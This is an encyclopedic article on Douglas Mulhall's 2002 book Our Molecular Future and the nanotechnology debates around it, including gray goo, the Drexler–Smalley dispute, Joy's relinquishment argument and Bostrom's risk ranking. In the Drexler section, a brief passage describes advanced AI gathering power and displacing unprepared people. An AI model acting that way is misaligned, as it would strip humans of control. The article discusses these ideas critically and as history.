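# Douglas Mulhall's Our Molecular Future: forecasts of nanotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence, and their risks

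## Mulhall's career and the nanotechnology debate before 2002

Douglas Mulhall is an environmental researcher, journalist and former documentary filmmaker. Prometheus Books published his *Our Molecular Future* in August 2002. The book is for general readers and covers nanotechnology (work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre), robotics, genetics and artificial intelligence, and the effects they might have in combination.

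The book is still of interest largely because Mulhall, who came from environmental journalism and water treatment, was warning ordinary readers in 2002 about machines smarter than people. Most of those who had written about that prospect were mathematicians, computer scientists or roboticists.

### From journalism to water treatment

The main sources on Mulhall's life are biographies that he or his associates evidently supplied. The fullest is *Douglas Mulhall*, a profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. It reads like promotional copy and contains small errors, such as listing the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 under 2009 and giving two different publication years for his second book. The outline of his career is plausible, but some of the larger claims have little outside support.

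According to the profile, Mulhall earned an honours degree in journalism and urban development at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1977. In the 1980s he co-directed and co-produced documentaries on social housing and the environment. Between 1985 and 2008 he worked for several film companies, including Greenpeace's.

According to the same account, he was co-founding chief executive of ICTV, the first commercial television and radio network in Ukraine, from 1990 to 1992. Other sources support the description of the station. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that a Ukrainian broadcasting concern and Story First Communications, a company originally registered in the United States, started it in 1991. Media Ownership Monitor's *ICTV* cites the channel's own claim to be the first privately owned one to cover all of Ukraine. Chatham House names no individual founders, so Mulhall's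 title rests on his own biography.

In 1992 Mulhall joined the Environmental Protection Encouragement Agency (EPEA), a Hamburg consultancy, and was its managing director until 1994. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings introduced the chemist Michael Braungart as EPEA's founder and scientific director. Braungart is one of the two originators of "Cradle to Cradle" design, which aims for every material in a product to be able to return safely to the soil or to industry. Mulhall has contributed to the Cradle to Cradle protocol and still works in that tradition.

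Mulhall's work closest to engineering was in Brazil. In 1990, researchers at the Hamburg Environmental Institute began planning a wastewater project for 600 residents of a neighbourhood in Silva Jardim, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. With a Brazilian partner organisation, they built and tested these systems from 1991, including in the city of Petrópolis, and Mulhall was the project's managing director from 1993 to 1997. The method passes sewage through water plants, soil plants and composting, which reduce the bacteria and organic load and take up nutrients to grow food on the site instead of releasing them into a river. The European Commission, the two municipalities and chemical companies such as Henkel and Bayer's Brazilian arm helped fund the research. The Lifeboat Foundation also credits Mulhall with designing water recycling systems that serve 100,000 earthquake survivors in Haiti.

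The 2002 author's note is consistent with this record, describing Mulhall as a "sustainable development specialist and technology journalist" who had managed institutes working on water recycling and flood prevention and had written for the *Futurist* and *Nanotechnology* magazine. Mulhall probably supplied the note too, but it is two decades older than the current profile and agrees with it on the water work.

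After *Our Molecular Future*, Mulhall turned mostly to medicine and product design. *The Calcium Bomb*, on a supposed link between "nanobacteria" and heart disease, followed within about two years. When *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* published papers on nanotechnology policy by Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues (2006), its contents page listed Mulhall as the author of *The Calcium Bomb*. He has been a consultant on the circular economy to Luxembourg's Ministry of the Economy since 2017, and helped create a standard data sheet on how far a product's materials can be reused. Also in 2017, he co-founded Elastrin Therapeutics, which uses drug-carrying nanoparticles to remove calcium deposits from damaged arteries. According to Lifeboat Foundation, the treatment has reversed artery hardening in pre-clinical work.

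### Drexler's assemblers and the gray goo problem

The debate that Mulhall entered goes back to *Engines Of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler contrasted two ways of making things. From flint axes to silicon chips, people have shaped atoms in bulk, by chipping, melting or etching them. Drexler's alternative was to place atoms a few at a time with a molecular assembler, a machine smaller than a cell. Under programmed control, it would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, let the two bond, and repeat this until the object was complete. If it could produce almost any stable arrangement of atoms, it could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

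His evidence was the living cell, where ribosomes already do programmed construction with molecules by linking amino acids into proteins in the order specified by a strand of RNA. He thought engineers would learn to design proteins, use protein machines to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond, and eventually make assemblers that worked in heat, cold or a vacuum. He also used cells to answer physical objections, such as the problem that heat makes molecules shake. Despite the shaking, some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations because they proofread the copy. He expected these developments to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036.

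The step from the ribosome to the assembler is the doubtful one. A ribosome joins a small set of building blocks into a chain, in water, and the chain folds by itself. This shows that one kind of programmed molecular construction is possible, but doesn't settle whether the general kind is. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued against the general kind in 2001. He said that an assembler's arms, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to control single atoms in so small a space, and that the atoms would stick to them.

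Self-replication, a machine's ability to make copies of itself, was essential to the scheme. One assembler placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of carbon, so useful production would require enormous numbers of them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's arithmetic. He assumed that a complete replicator, with its arms, instruction tape, tape reader and simple computer, would contain a billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. In ten hours the original alone could make 36 copies, but because the copies also replicate, the population would double 36 times, to about 68.7 billion. In less than a day the replicators would together weigh a ton.

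Replicators growing in a bottle of chemicals stop when the chemicals run out. The danger was a replicator that could live on what it found outdoors. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells crowding out real plants, and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. The name was meant to convey that a replicator might outcompete every living thing and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass, not to describe its colour or texture.

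The same chapter also warns about artificial intelligence, though gray goo later took most of the attention. Drexler wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability, and that advanced systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people who had not prepared. He was at least as worried about governments. A state with assemblers and capable AI would no longer need its citizens as workers or soldiers, and an oppressive one might get rid of them. His proposed safeguards included replicators that check several copies of their own instructions to resist mutation. He did not want research to stop, since he thought the technology race would continue anyway. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* traces the institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, to the aim of securing the benefits while preventing accidents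 and misuse.

Meanwhile, others were using the word "nanotechnology" more broadly than he did. The number of research papers on the subject grew by about 27% a year through the 1990s, and most had nothing to do with assemblers. Open Philanthropy points out that carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, although neither allows anyone to manufacture large objects atom by atom under program control. A forecast about "nanotechnology" from around 2000 can therefore refer to fine particles already on sale or to machines that nobody had built.

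### Joy's case for giving up some research

The argument reached a much larger public in the spring of 2000, when *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for an end to some lines of research. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Markoff (2000) reported the essay as a break with an industry that was normally optimistic and pleased with itself.

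Joy dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about people merging with robots. He had enjoyed reading Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists had then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist he trusted told him that electronics made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of his day, enough for an intelligent robot. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within twenty years.

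His central argument was that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons had tended to need large facilities. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even one person. Companies were also developing them for profit, while governments had developed the older weapons in secret laboratories.

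Joy then considered ways to avoid these dangers. Settling other planets, he argued, would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that the shield could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He expected similar trouble with shields against robots and engineered organisms. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

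Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy afterwards, and the international convention of 1972 followed. The comparison has weaknesses that do not refute Joy's case for the danger but make his remedy much harder to defend. Germ weapons had almost no commercial value, while Joy conceded that his three technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. Enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, and an ethical code under which scientists would report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Even with the convention in place, the Soviet Union, which had signed it, went on to run a large secret weapons programme.

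### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil shared Joy's sense of what was possible but rejected his remedy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters wrongly assume progress will continue at its present speed. He described technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to make the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself rises. Each method eventually reaches its limit, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, and another replaces it.

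His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, which showed a trend that began before the transistor and the silicon chip. The computing speed that a fixed sum could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He then extended the argument to technology as a whole, estimating that its rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the 2001 rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, with the first 100 achieved in only 25 years. Both figures follow if each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and another 40 in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first 100 years of progress take about 30 years,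 and the century brings about 15,000. The larger difficulty is that "the rate of technical progress" has no unit, whereas computing speed per dollar can be measured, and the list of breakthroughs behind that rate depends on who draws it up.

Kurzweil used this calculation when a Nobel laureate on a panel dismissed Joy's fears because self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He answered that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that accelerating progress would shorten it to about 25. That would be around 2026. After that, he expected the Singularity, a period of change so fast that unenhanced humans could not follow it, driven by minds that redesign themselves to think faster. He was calm about this prospect and expected people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation would remain human in a wider sense. He also expected the new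 intelligences to look after those who stayed biological, using a trivial share of their powers. The exponential argument does not support that last expectation, because the rate of progress is no guide to what such minds would want.

### Convergence

Joy had grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics by a danger they shared, while others grouped much the same fields by how each could help the rest advance. They claimed that nanotechnology, robotics, genetics and artificial intelligence speed one another up and merge, an idea called convergence. For example, faster computers help to design molecules, and better control of molecules makes it possible to build faster computers.

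In June 2002 the idea received a form of official backing in the United States with *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Its editors were Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the federal nanotechnology programme, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. Their four fields were slightly different: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They expected these to merge because living tissue, computer chips and brains all consist of the same kinds of atoms and molecules, so tools for working at the nanoscale would serve all four fields. The aim was to extend human abilities, and the report's tone was far closer to Kurzweil's than to Joy's.

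The report came out two months before Mulhall's book, probably too late for him to use. His subtitle includes Joy's three technologies and adds artificial intelligence.

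## The forecasts of 2002 and their reception

Mulhall presented convergence to readers of popular science. Simon & Schuster's catalogue lists *Our Molecular Future* at 350 pages, while the Wellcome Collection in London, which holds a copy, lists it at 392.

Ten of the 23 chapters in *Our Molecular Future* are about natural disasters. According to Mitchell Howe, who reviewed the book unfavourably in 2004, its endnotes mostly cite science and technology news. Mulhall told readers that he preferred sources "one step removed from the highly technical realm of scientific journals", so that they could follow up the background themselves. But news stories tend to leave out the conditions under which a laboratory result holds, and Howe thought Mulhall did too, for instance when he wrote about physicists stopping light. Howe also found that Mulhall slipped into describing the future in the present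 tense, so that an inattentive reader could lose track of whether he meant the present or the future.

### From atoms to thinking robots

Mulhall forecast that control over single atoms would give people very cheap manufacturing and far more powerful computers. The computers would make possible robots that think, feel and reproduce, which he called Robo sapiens. Meanwhile, genetics and devices inside the body would change people. In its description of the book, the publisher promises machines that scour arteries to prevent heart disease, along with cars and clothes that change colour on demand.

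In July 2002, Mulhall explained the first steps in nanotechnology, which he took from Drexler, on *Coast to Coast AM*, Art Bell's late-night American radio show. According to From the High Desert's *Nanotechnology* (2002), a page in an online archive of Bell's broadcasts, he listed three requirements: moving individual atoms, building molecular machines that copy themselves, and assembling those into larger machines. Only the first had been achieved by 2002. Researchers at IBM had begun moving atoms in the late 1980s with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is fine enough to image and push them one at a time.

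Some steps in this chain depend less on the earlier ones than it might appear. Cheap manufacturing does require the second step, because a single assembler is far too slow to make anything useful. But computers could get faster without it if chip makers went on shrinking transistors by etching silicon in bulk, so robots might arrive without assemblers. The step from computing power to thought is the least certain, because a faster machine still needs the right program.

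### The desktop fabricator and its economics

Much of the economic forecast rests on a desktop fabricator that Mulhall imagined in every home. It would turn a digital design into almost any solid object at practically no cost. *Publishers Weekly*, in its review of the book, compared the machine to an ink-jet printer.

If such a machine worked, people could copy a chair or a telephone as easily as a music file. The price of such goods would fall towards the cost of the raw material and energy, and the companies that make, ship and sell them would lose their customers. Possessions would also go out of date quickly, since people could download better versions. In its description of the book, the publisher mentions "greatly accelerated obsolescence" but also promises readers greater financial security and an economic renaissance.

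Mulhall returned to the subject on Bell's show in February 2005. According to the summary in From the High Desert's *Nanotechnology* (2005), he said that desktop manufacturing could make entire industries obsolete overnight and destabilise economies that depend on mining and mass production. The programme's own page, Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotechnology* (2005), lists the collapse of the patent system among the highlights. It does not give his reasoning, but a patent holder could hardly sue millions of households the way it can sue a rival factory.

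Some things would stay scarce. An assembler rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another, so lithium batteries would still require mined lithium. Land would stay scarce too, and on page 251 Mulhall asks what happens to its price "when owners can construct palatial homes at low cost". Buyers who spend almost nothing on construction can bid more for the site, which would raise prices in popular places. But cheap construction would also make it worthwhile to build higher or on difficult ground, and the extra living space would lower prices. The outcome would probably differ between a city centre and a remote hillside. Mulhall then asks what happens to real estate if a tsunami puts the coastline under water.

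By 2005 Mulhall regarded this economic upheaval as a greater danger than gray goo. He had taken gray goo more seriously in July 2002, when he told Bell that replicators could in theory consume the world in weeks. Even then, he cited nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's objection that resistance from the living environment would limit a runaway swarm. In September 2003, according to From the High Desert's *Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that nature evolves a counterbalance to every runaway monster. This argument is weak because evolution needs many generations, and Drexler's replicators would double every 1,000 seconds.

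In 2005 Mulhall called gray goo "not feasible", in the words of Coast to Coast AM's summary. According to the same summary, he named engineered viruses among the greatest risks because a few people with fairly primitive equipment could make them. He seems to have considered both viruses and economic disruption greater risks than gray goo, without saying which of the two was worse.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

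The fabricator would work only if a machine can build things by pressing molecules together at chosen spots, which researchers call mechanosynthesis. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, almost a year before Mulhall's book came out, Smalley objected that an assembler's arms would be too thick and too sticky. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He reasoned that the atoms in a reaction all affect one another, so an assembler would have to control all of them at once, with a separate arm for each.

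Drexler, Freitas and several colleagues replied later that year that nobody had proposed such arms. Many reactions involve only two partners. A surface can hold one and a single tool the other, while the remaining atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Drexler and his colleagues accepted that stickiness would spoil some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would spoil them all. They also pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins without either problem.

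*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water, so living things can make wood and bone but not steel, titanium or a crystal of silicon. He wanted to hear about any enzyme-like chemistry Drexler had in mind that worked without water.

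Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. He described a factory small enough to fit on a desk, in which conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions in a liquid. Since each molecule meets only its intended partner, most unwanted reactions never start. He treated breakdowns and errors as engineering problems that spare parts and computer control could solve.

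Smalley still disagreed in his last letter. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms must pass through a precise series of arrangements to form the right product. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably this way.

Smalley's first objection was weak because it addressed a machine Drexler had not proposed. He also overstated the point about water, since some enzymes work in other liquids. His final objection was much better. Drexler could answer it only with calculations and analogies, and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains no complete blueprint for an assembler. Freitas and Merkle later noted that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication as such. The objections would not apply to a robot that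 copied itself from ready-made parts.

The exchange also bears on Mulhall's ranking of the dangers. Drexler now said that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A machine that sits on a desk and needs prepared chemicals could not consume a forest, but it could still put a manufacturer out of business. Mulhall was also moving towards ordinary chemistry. In the 2003 broadcast he said that real progress was coming from chemistry, not from picking up single atoms. His examples were stain-resistant fabrics, longer-lasting tennis balls and transparent sunscreens, which were real products but not steps towards a fabricator.

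### What exists in 2026

In the February 2005 broadcast, Mulhall estimated that assemblers could be working within 15 to 20 years, or between 2020 and 2025. Other well-known technologists were just as hopeful. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, took Drexler's side and expected molecular assembly to help fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Neil Gershenfeld, who set up small public workshops with computer-controlled tools, foresaw molecular machines on desktops within two decades, according to Foresight Institute's *Gershenfeld desktop molecular machines within 20 years*.

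The physicist Michio Kaku was more cautious. When gray goo came up on Bell's show in May 2001, he said that people did not yet know how to build a self-replicating machine on a table top, let alone one made of molecules. According to Vollum's *Michio Kaku on Assemblers*, Kaku suggested discussing it again around the middle of the century. No one had built an assembler by the end of 2025, so Kaku has been right so far.

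The closest work comes from the company CBN Nano Technologies, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. Its researchers reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a sharp metal tip moves over a surface. Nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of such a tip are arranged, and they can shift during an experiment. The researchers instead stand specially designed molecules on one surface and move a flat piece of silicon across them. Each molecule serves as a probe for imaging the silicon and as a tool for changing it, so the researchers can carry out a reaction, check the result and return to the same spot with another tool.

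Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, describes three sets of experiments. In the first, the team pressed a tool against a chosen hydrogen atom on the silicon and pulled the atom off in 27 of 28 attempts. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report the second set in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They placed pairs of carbon atoms on prepared sites, producing the intended first structure in more than 90% of attempts, and bonded a second pair to one already there. The longest chain they made had four carbon atoms. In the third set, a redesigned tool removed silicon atoms in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, or −196 °C.

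Biostasis concludes that these results support Drexler, and they do on the narrow question of stickiness. A tool held carbon and released it where the researchers wanted it, so stickiness is not a universal barrier, though Smalley's list of reactions is still short. The newsletter has a stake in this, since its readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it also says that nobody has built an assembler.

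Errors also add up quickly. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, a run of 100 steps will be free of mistakes fewer than three times in 100,000, and Drexler's replicator would have contained a billion atoms. The team did find and remove one misplaced silicon atom, which is a start on error correction. But the work takes place in an extreme vacuum, one operation at a time, with tools that change when used.

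Others are trying proteins, which Drexler suggested as a starting point in 1986. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, a £50 million British research programme, supports 11 teams that want to use proteins to assemble materials such as optical fibres and magnets. The fabricator would have needed to combine molecular precision with reliable production on an industrial scale, which, according to ARIA, no current manufacturing process does.

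A more recent blurb for the book describes desktop factories as "already in use", which is true only if 3D printers count as desktop factories. An ordinary home 3D printer can make a phone case but not a phone. It melts plastic and lays it down in layers, a way of shaping material in bulk that Drexler wanted to replace.

It has not posed much of a threat to factories either. *Towards Personalized On Demand Manufacturing* (2023) describes an industry that still relied on expensive specialised machines to make huge numbers of identical parts, much as Ford did in 1923. Printers that work in layers close to the atomic scale exist, but many of the known buyers are universities and research organisations. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* mentions one that ATLANT 3D installed at the Slovak Academy of Sciences in June 2026. Mulhall's economic forecast is still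 untested because the machine it depends on does not exist.

### Reviews, awards and publicity

*Publishers Weekly* reviewed Mulhall's book before it came out, apparently when Prometheus still planned to release it in April 2002. The reviewer found Mulhall exuberant but repetitive, and too vague about how nanotechnology would lead to computers powerful enough for thinking robots. The reviewer called his ideas "more science fiction than science", entertaining but not especially thought-provoking. The complaint about vagueness is more useful than the comparison to science fiction, because it identifies a missing step in the argument. Any forecast about machines nobody has built will sound like science fiction, whether or not it turns out to be right.

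Few other reviews are known. Book News, a service that wrote short notices of new titles, called the speculation in Mulhall's book "somewhat scattershot". There is no sign of a review in *Library Journal*, *Booklist* or *Choice*, which American librarians use to decide what to buy. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, a Christian research centre in Illinois, includes the book in an online bibliography, but the entry is not a review.

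The book received some recognition in the science category of the 2003 Independent Publisher Book Awards. The bookseller Tertulia lists it as a finalist, while World of Books describes it as "commended". The praise from *New Scientist* is harder to confirm. Mulhall's biography says the magazine listed the book as a must-read, and the later blurb also mentions the magazine's praise, but both texts are promotional and the blurb gives no issue or date.

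*The Futurist* carried an article by Mulhall. Coast to Coast AM's *Colliding into the Future* summarises his claim that several of his forecasts had come true by the time the book went on sale. His examples were super-strong aerogels, the malaria genome, computers that beat stockbrokers, and "nanobacteria" as a treatable cause of heart disease. Forecasts that come true this quickly are better evidence of his reading of the science news than of his foresight. The last example has not held up, as later researchers concluded that the supposed bacteria were nonliving mineral particles.

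Mulhall had far more room to explain his ideas on radio than in any review of the book. The July 2002 broadcast, a few weeks before the official publication date, ran for almost three hours, and Bell invited him back in 2003 and 2005. The setting probably did little for his standing among scientists. Coast to Coast AM's *The Future of Nanotechnology*, which appears to describe the 2002 show, says the first hour dealt with a possible underwater complex near Cuba and a meteorite that may have destroyed an ancient civilisation.

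Ordinary readers have been slightly kinder than *Publishers Weekly*. On Goodreads, 57 people have rated Mulhall's book about 3.5 stars out of five on average. One of them, David Evans, wrote in 2019 that many of its predictions had not come true, but he still recommended it to anyone interested in nanotechnology.

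## Molecular machines against natural catastrophes, and the objection of 2004

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, but Mulhall thought people might need those technologies to survive a natural catastrophe. In his article for *The Futurist*, quoted in Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotech in Leaps and Bounds* (2003), he wrote that the reason for going ahead with them may be to "win the race against nature's next onslaught". His examples were a sudden change of climate, a volcanic eruption and an asteroid strike.

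Mulhall argues that earthquakes, tsunamis, eruptions and asteroid strikes happen more often than people assume, and that a globalised economy is badly exposed to them. He claims that only molecular technology could lessen the worst of them, so people should foster it in spite of its dangers.

### How often disasters strike, and what stops them

The book's description in the Simon & Schuster catalogue presents natural extremes as part of a cycle, "recurring more often than we've thought possible". According to Coast to Coast AM's *Nanobacteria, Climate & Technology* (2004), Mulhall gave two examples on the radio in June 2004: two years without a summer from AD 536, and another sudden shift about 10,000 years ago that shows up in ice cores and tree rings. He suggested that methane hydrate, an icy compound of methane and water found under the sea floor, had escaped into the air, perhaps after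 an asteroid strike.

Tree rings narrow suddenly around 536 and again around 541, and temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell by as much as 3 °C, according to *Volcanoes, Comet Crashes, and Changes in the Sun* (2016). But methane traps heat, so a release of it would better explain a sudden warming than this cooling.

The asteroid is doubtful too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Out of the blue* (2008) reports an estimate by the geologist Dallas Abbott that impacts had upset the climate perhaps five times in the last 6,000 years. Most scientists were unconvinced. Donald Yeomans, an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that "impacts are the solution of choice when you don't have any data". Sulphur in polar ice has since pointed to large volcanic eruptions around 536 and 540. The episode therefore supports Mulhall's worry about eruptions much more than his worry about asteroids.

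Less is known about how Mulhall argued that the world economy is exposed. Howe mentions that a discussion of "global connectivity" links the disaster chapters to the technology chapters, but does not describe it. The claim is easy to believe, since a fairly modest eruption in Iceland in April 2010 closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days and disrupted flights on other continents.

Mulhall's whole argument depends on its least supported claim, that nothing else would work. According to *Publishers Weekly*, he saw the technology as the only way to combat massive earthquakes, asteroid collisions and tsunamis big enough to flood the entire east coast of North America. Yet some of his own proposals were much more modest and called for sensors, which don't require assemblers. In January 2003 he suggested a tsunami warning system spread across the ocean floor, and in June 2004 he thought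 nanotechnology might help to detect changes in methane hydrate.

Earthquakes have an even simpler remedy. Most of the deaths come from collapsing buildings, and engineers already know how to make buildings that stay up. According to Coast to Coast AM, Mulhall brought up the New Madrid earthquake zone near St Louis on a later programme about using nanotechnology to protect people. The United States Geological Survey marked the bicentennial of that zone's great earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 with a podcast, *New Madrid Earthquake Bicentennial*, in which Michael Blanpied argued that with good buildings nobody need die in an earthquake. That is too strong, since earthquakes also kill through landslides and tsunamis.

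### The eruption and the asteroid

The book presents its most ambitious defence in a story about the future. In Howe's retelling, a mega-eruption begins in California, with earthquakes, tsunamis and a stifling plume of dust, but self-replicating machines turn it into a "dud". They multiply by the trillions in the crust, oceans and atmosphere, feeding on the molecules there. Howe does not explain how the machines quiet the volcano.

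"Trillions" of these machines would amount to very little material. At the rate Drexler assumed in the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, one replicator becomes about 69 billion in ten hours and more than a trillion after four more doublings, at about 11 hours. If each machine contains a billion atoms, mostly carbon, a trillion of them weigh about 20 milligrams.

To have any effect on a volcano, the machines would have to go on doubling long after that. If nothing slowed them down, in a little over 29 hours they would contain as much carbon as every living thing on Earth. A swarm that can grow this way in the open, on whatever it finds, has the ability that makes gray goo frightening. Mulhall's defence would need a reliable way to stop it.

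According to Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002* (2002), he also told Bell that nanotechnology might make it possible to take apart an incoming asteroid molecule by molecule. This looks unnecessarily difficult. An asteroid one kilometre across weighs more than a billion tonnes. If processing each kilogram took 100 megajoules, Freitas's figure for building nanomachines by fairly wasteful methods, all the sunlight falling on the asteroid would take nearly 4,000 years to supply the energy. Machines could shorten this by spreading solar panels far beyond the asteroid or cutting it into lumps instead of molecules, but the pieces would still be heading for Earth unless something also pushed them aside.

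Pushing the whole asteroid is much easier if there is time. Changing its speed by two centimetres per second ten years ahead of impact shifts it by more than 6,000 kilometres, about the radius of the Earth.

### Howe's objection

Howe thought Mulhall had his priorities reversed. Mulhall opens the part called "Nature's Time Bombs" by citing a ranking of existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Howe pointed out that natural calamities are at the bottom of that ranking, and that earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis are not on it at all. Yet they take up much of the next 90 pages, while the misuse of nanotechnology, which is at the top, gets hardly any space.

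The ranking comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) largely supports Howe. Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, an engineered germ fifth and accidental gray goo sixth. Natural disease is ninth, an asteroid or comet tenth, and runaway global warming eleventh and last. He left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity. Ordinary earthquakes and eruptions appear only among the hazards people have long experience with.

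Howe puts more weight on the list than Bostrom did. Bostrom offered its order as a basis for discussion and made no firm claims for it.

Bostrom's reason for the ranking is stronger than the ranking itself. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so those hazards are unlikely to wipe them out in the next century or two. There is no such record for new technologies. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be about 1 in 500 million. Bostrom also pointed out a weakness in this kind of reasoning. Only survivors can look back, so they will always find that their ancestors survived, however great the danger was.

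Howe also objected to the volcano-fighting machines themselves. He accepted that engineers might be able to keep them under control, and said that if anything could justify them, an eruption on that scale would. But he worried that in a society where self-replication was commonplace, too many people would have the chance to put a careless or malicious flaw into a design and turn it into "a fatal cancer of the biosphere". Bostrom, who had a similar fear, thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against one, so there would probably be a period in which the world was vulnerable.

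Howe added that natural risk grows imperceptibly while technological risk accelerates. Natural disasters would therefore matter most over a very long future, and he doubted that recognisable humans would still be in charge by then. That doubt rests on forecasts by Kurzweil and others that are as speculative as anything in Mulhall's book, but Howe's complaint about replicators does not depend on them.

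### Freitas's limits on runaway growth

Mulhall had an answer to the fear of gray goo. He had told Bell about Freitas's work. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the first serious attempt to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment.

Freitas began with a worse case than Drexler's, estimating that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Unimpeded, it could convert the world's living matter into copies of itself in under three hours. He then worked out what would slow it down.

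Heat is the most important limit. Freitas expected that making one kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 megajoules. A swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. A faster swarm would be hotter and easier to detect. Even if it heated the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, its last doubling would take about 12 days. Much more efficient machines could avoid this limit, but Freitas knew of no design for them.

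Distance would restrain an accident much more than a planned attack. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the world from a single starting point, but 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Chemistry would also slow some designs. Living things contain little sulphur, so a replicator that needed a lot of it might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

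Living things also grow back, and Freitas estimated that a slow swarm would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to overcome this regrowth. Mulhall had cited this biological resistance to Bell, but it is one of the weakest limits in the paper, since a swarm that finished in 20 months would easily consume biomass faster than it grew back. Freitas was reassuring mainly because he thought the heat would give people time to respond, provided they were watching from satellites and had defences ready.

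His figures count against the eruption story. Nanomachines of the kind he studied need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre to do much. The heat flowing through ordinary rock could supply at most about four millionths of a watt per cubic metre, which is 25 billion times too little. Machines beside a magma chamber could collect more power, because the rock there is hotter and its temperature changes more steeply over distance, but they would have to make up an enormous shortfall.

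Replicators could find more raw material in the oceans and the air, where they would be dangerous. Methane deposits under the sea floor hold roughly ten to twenty times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas described replicators that multiply on the seabed and then come ashore. He also described airborne ones that build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. In the worst case, the airborne replicators could block all sunlight in two days, going from 1% to 100% in only about three and a half hours. He thought better dust monitors might detect them sooner.

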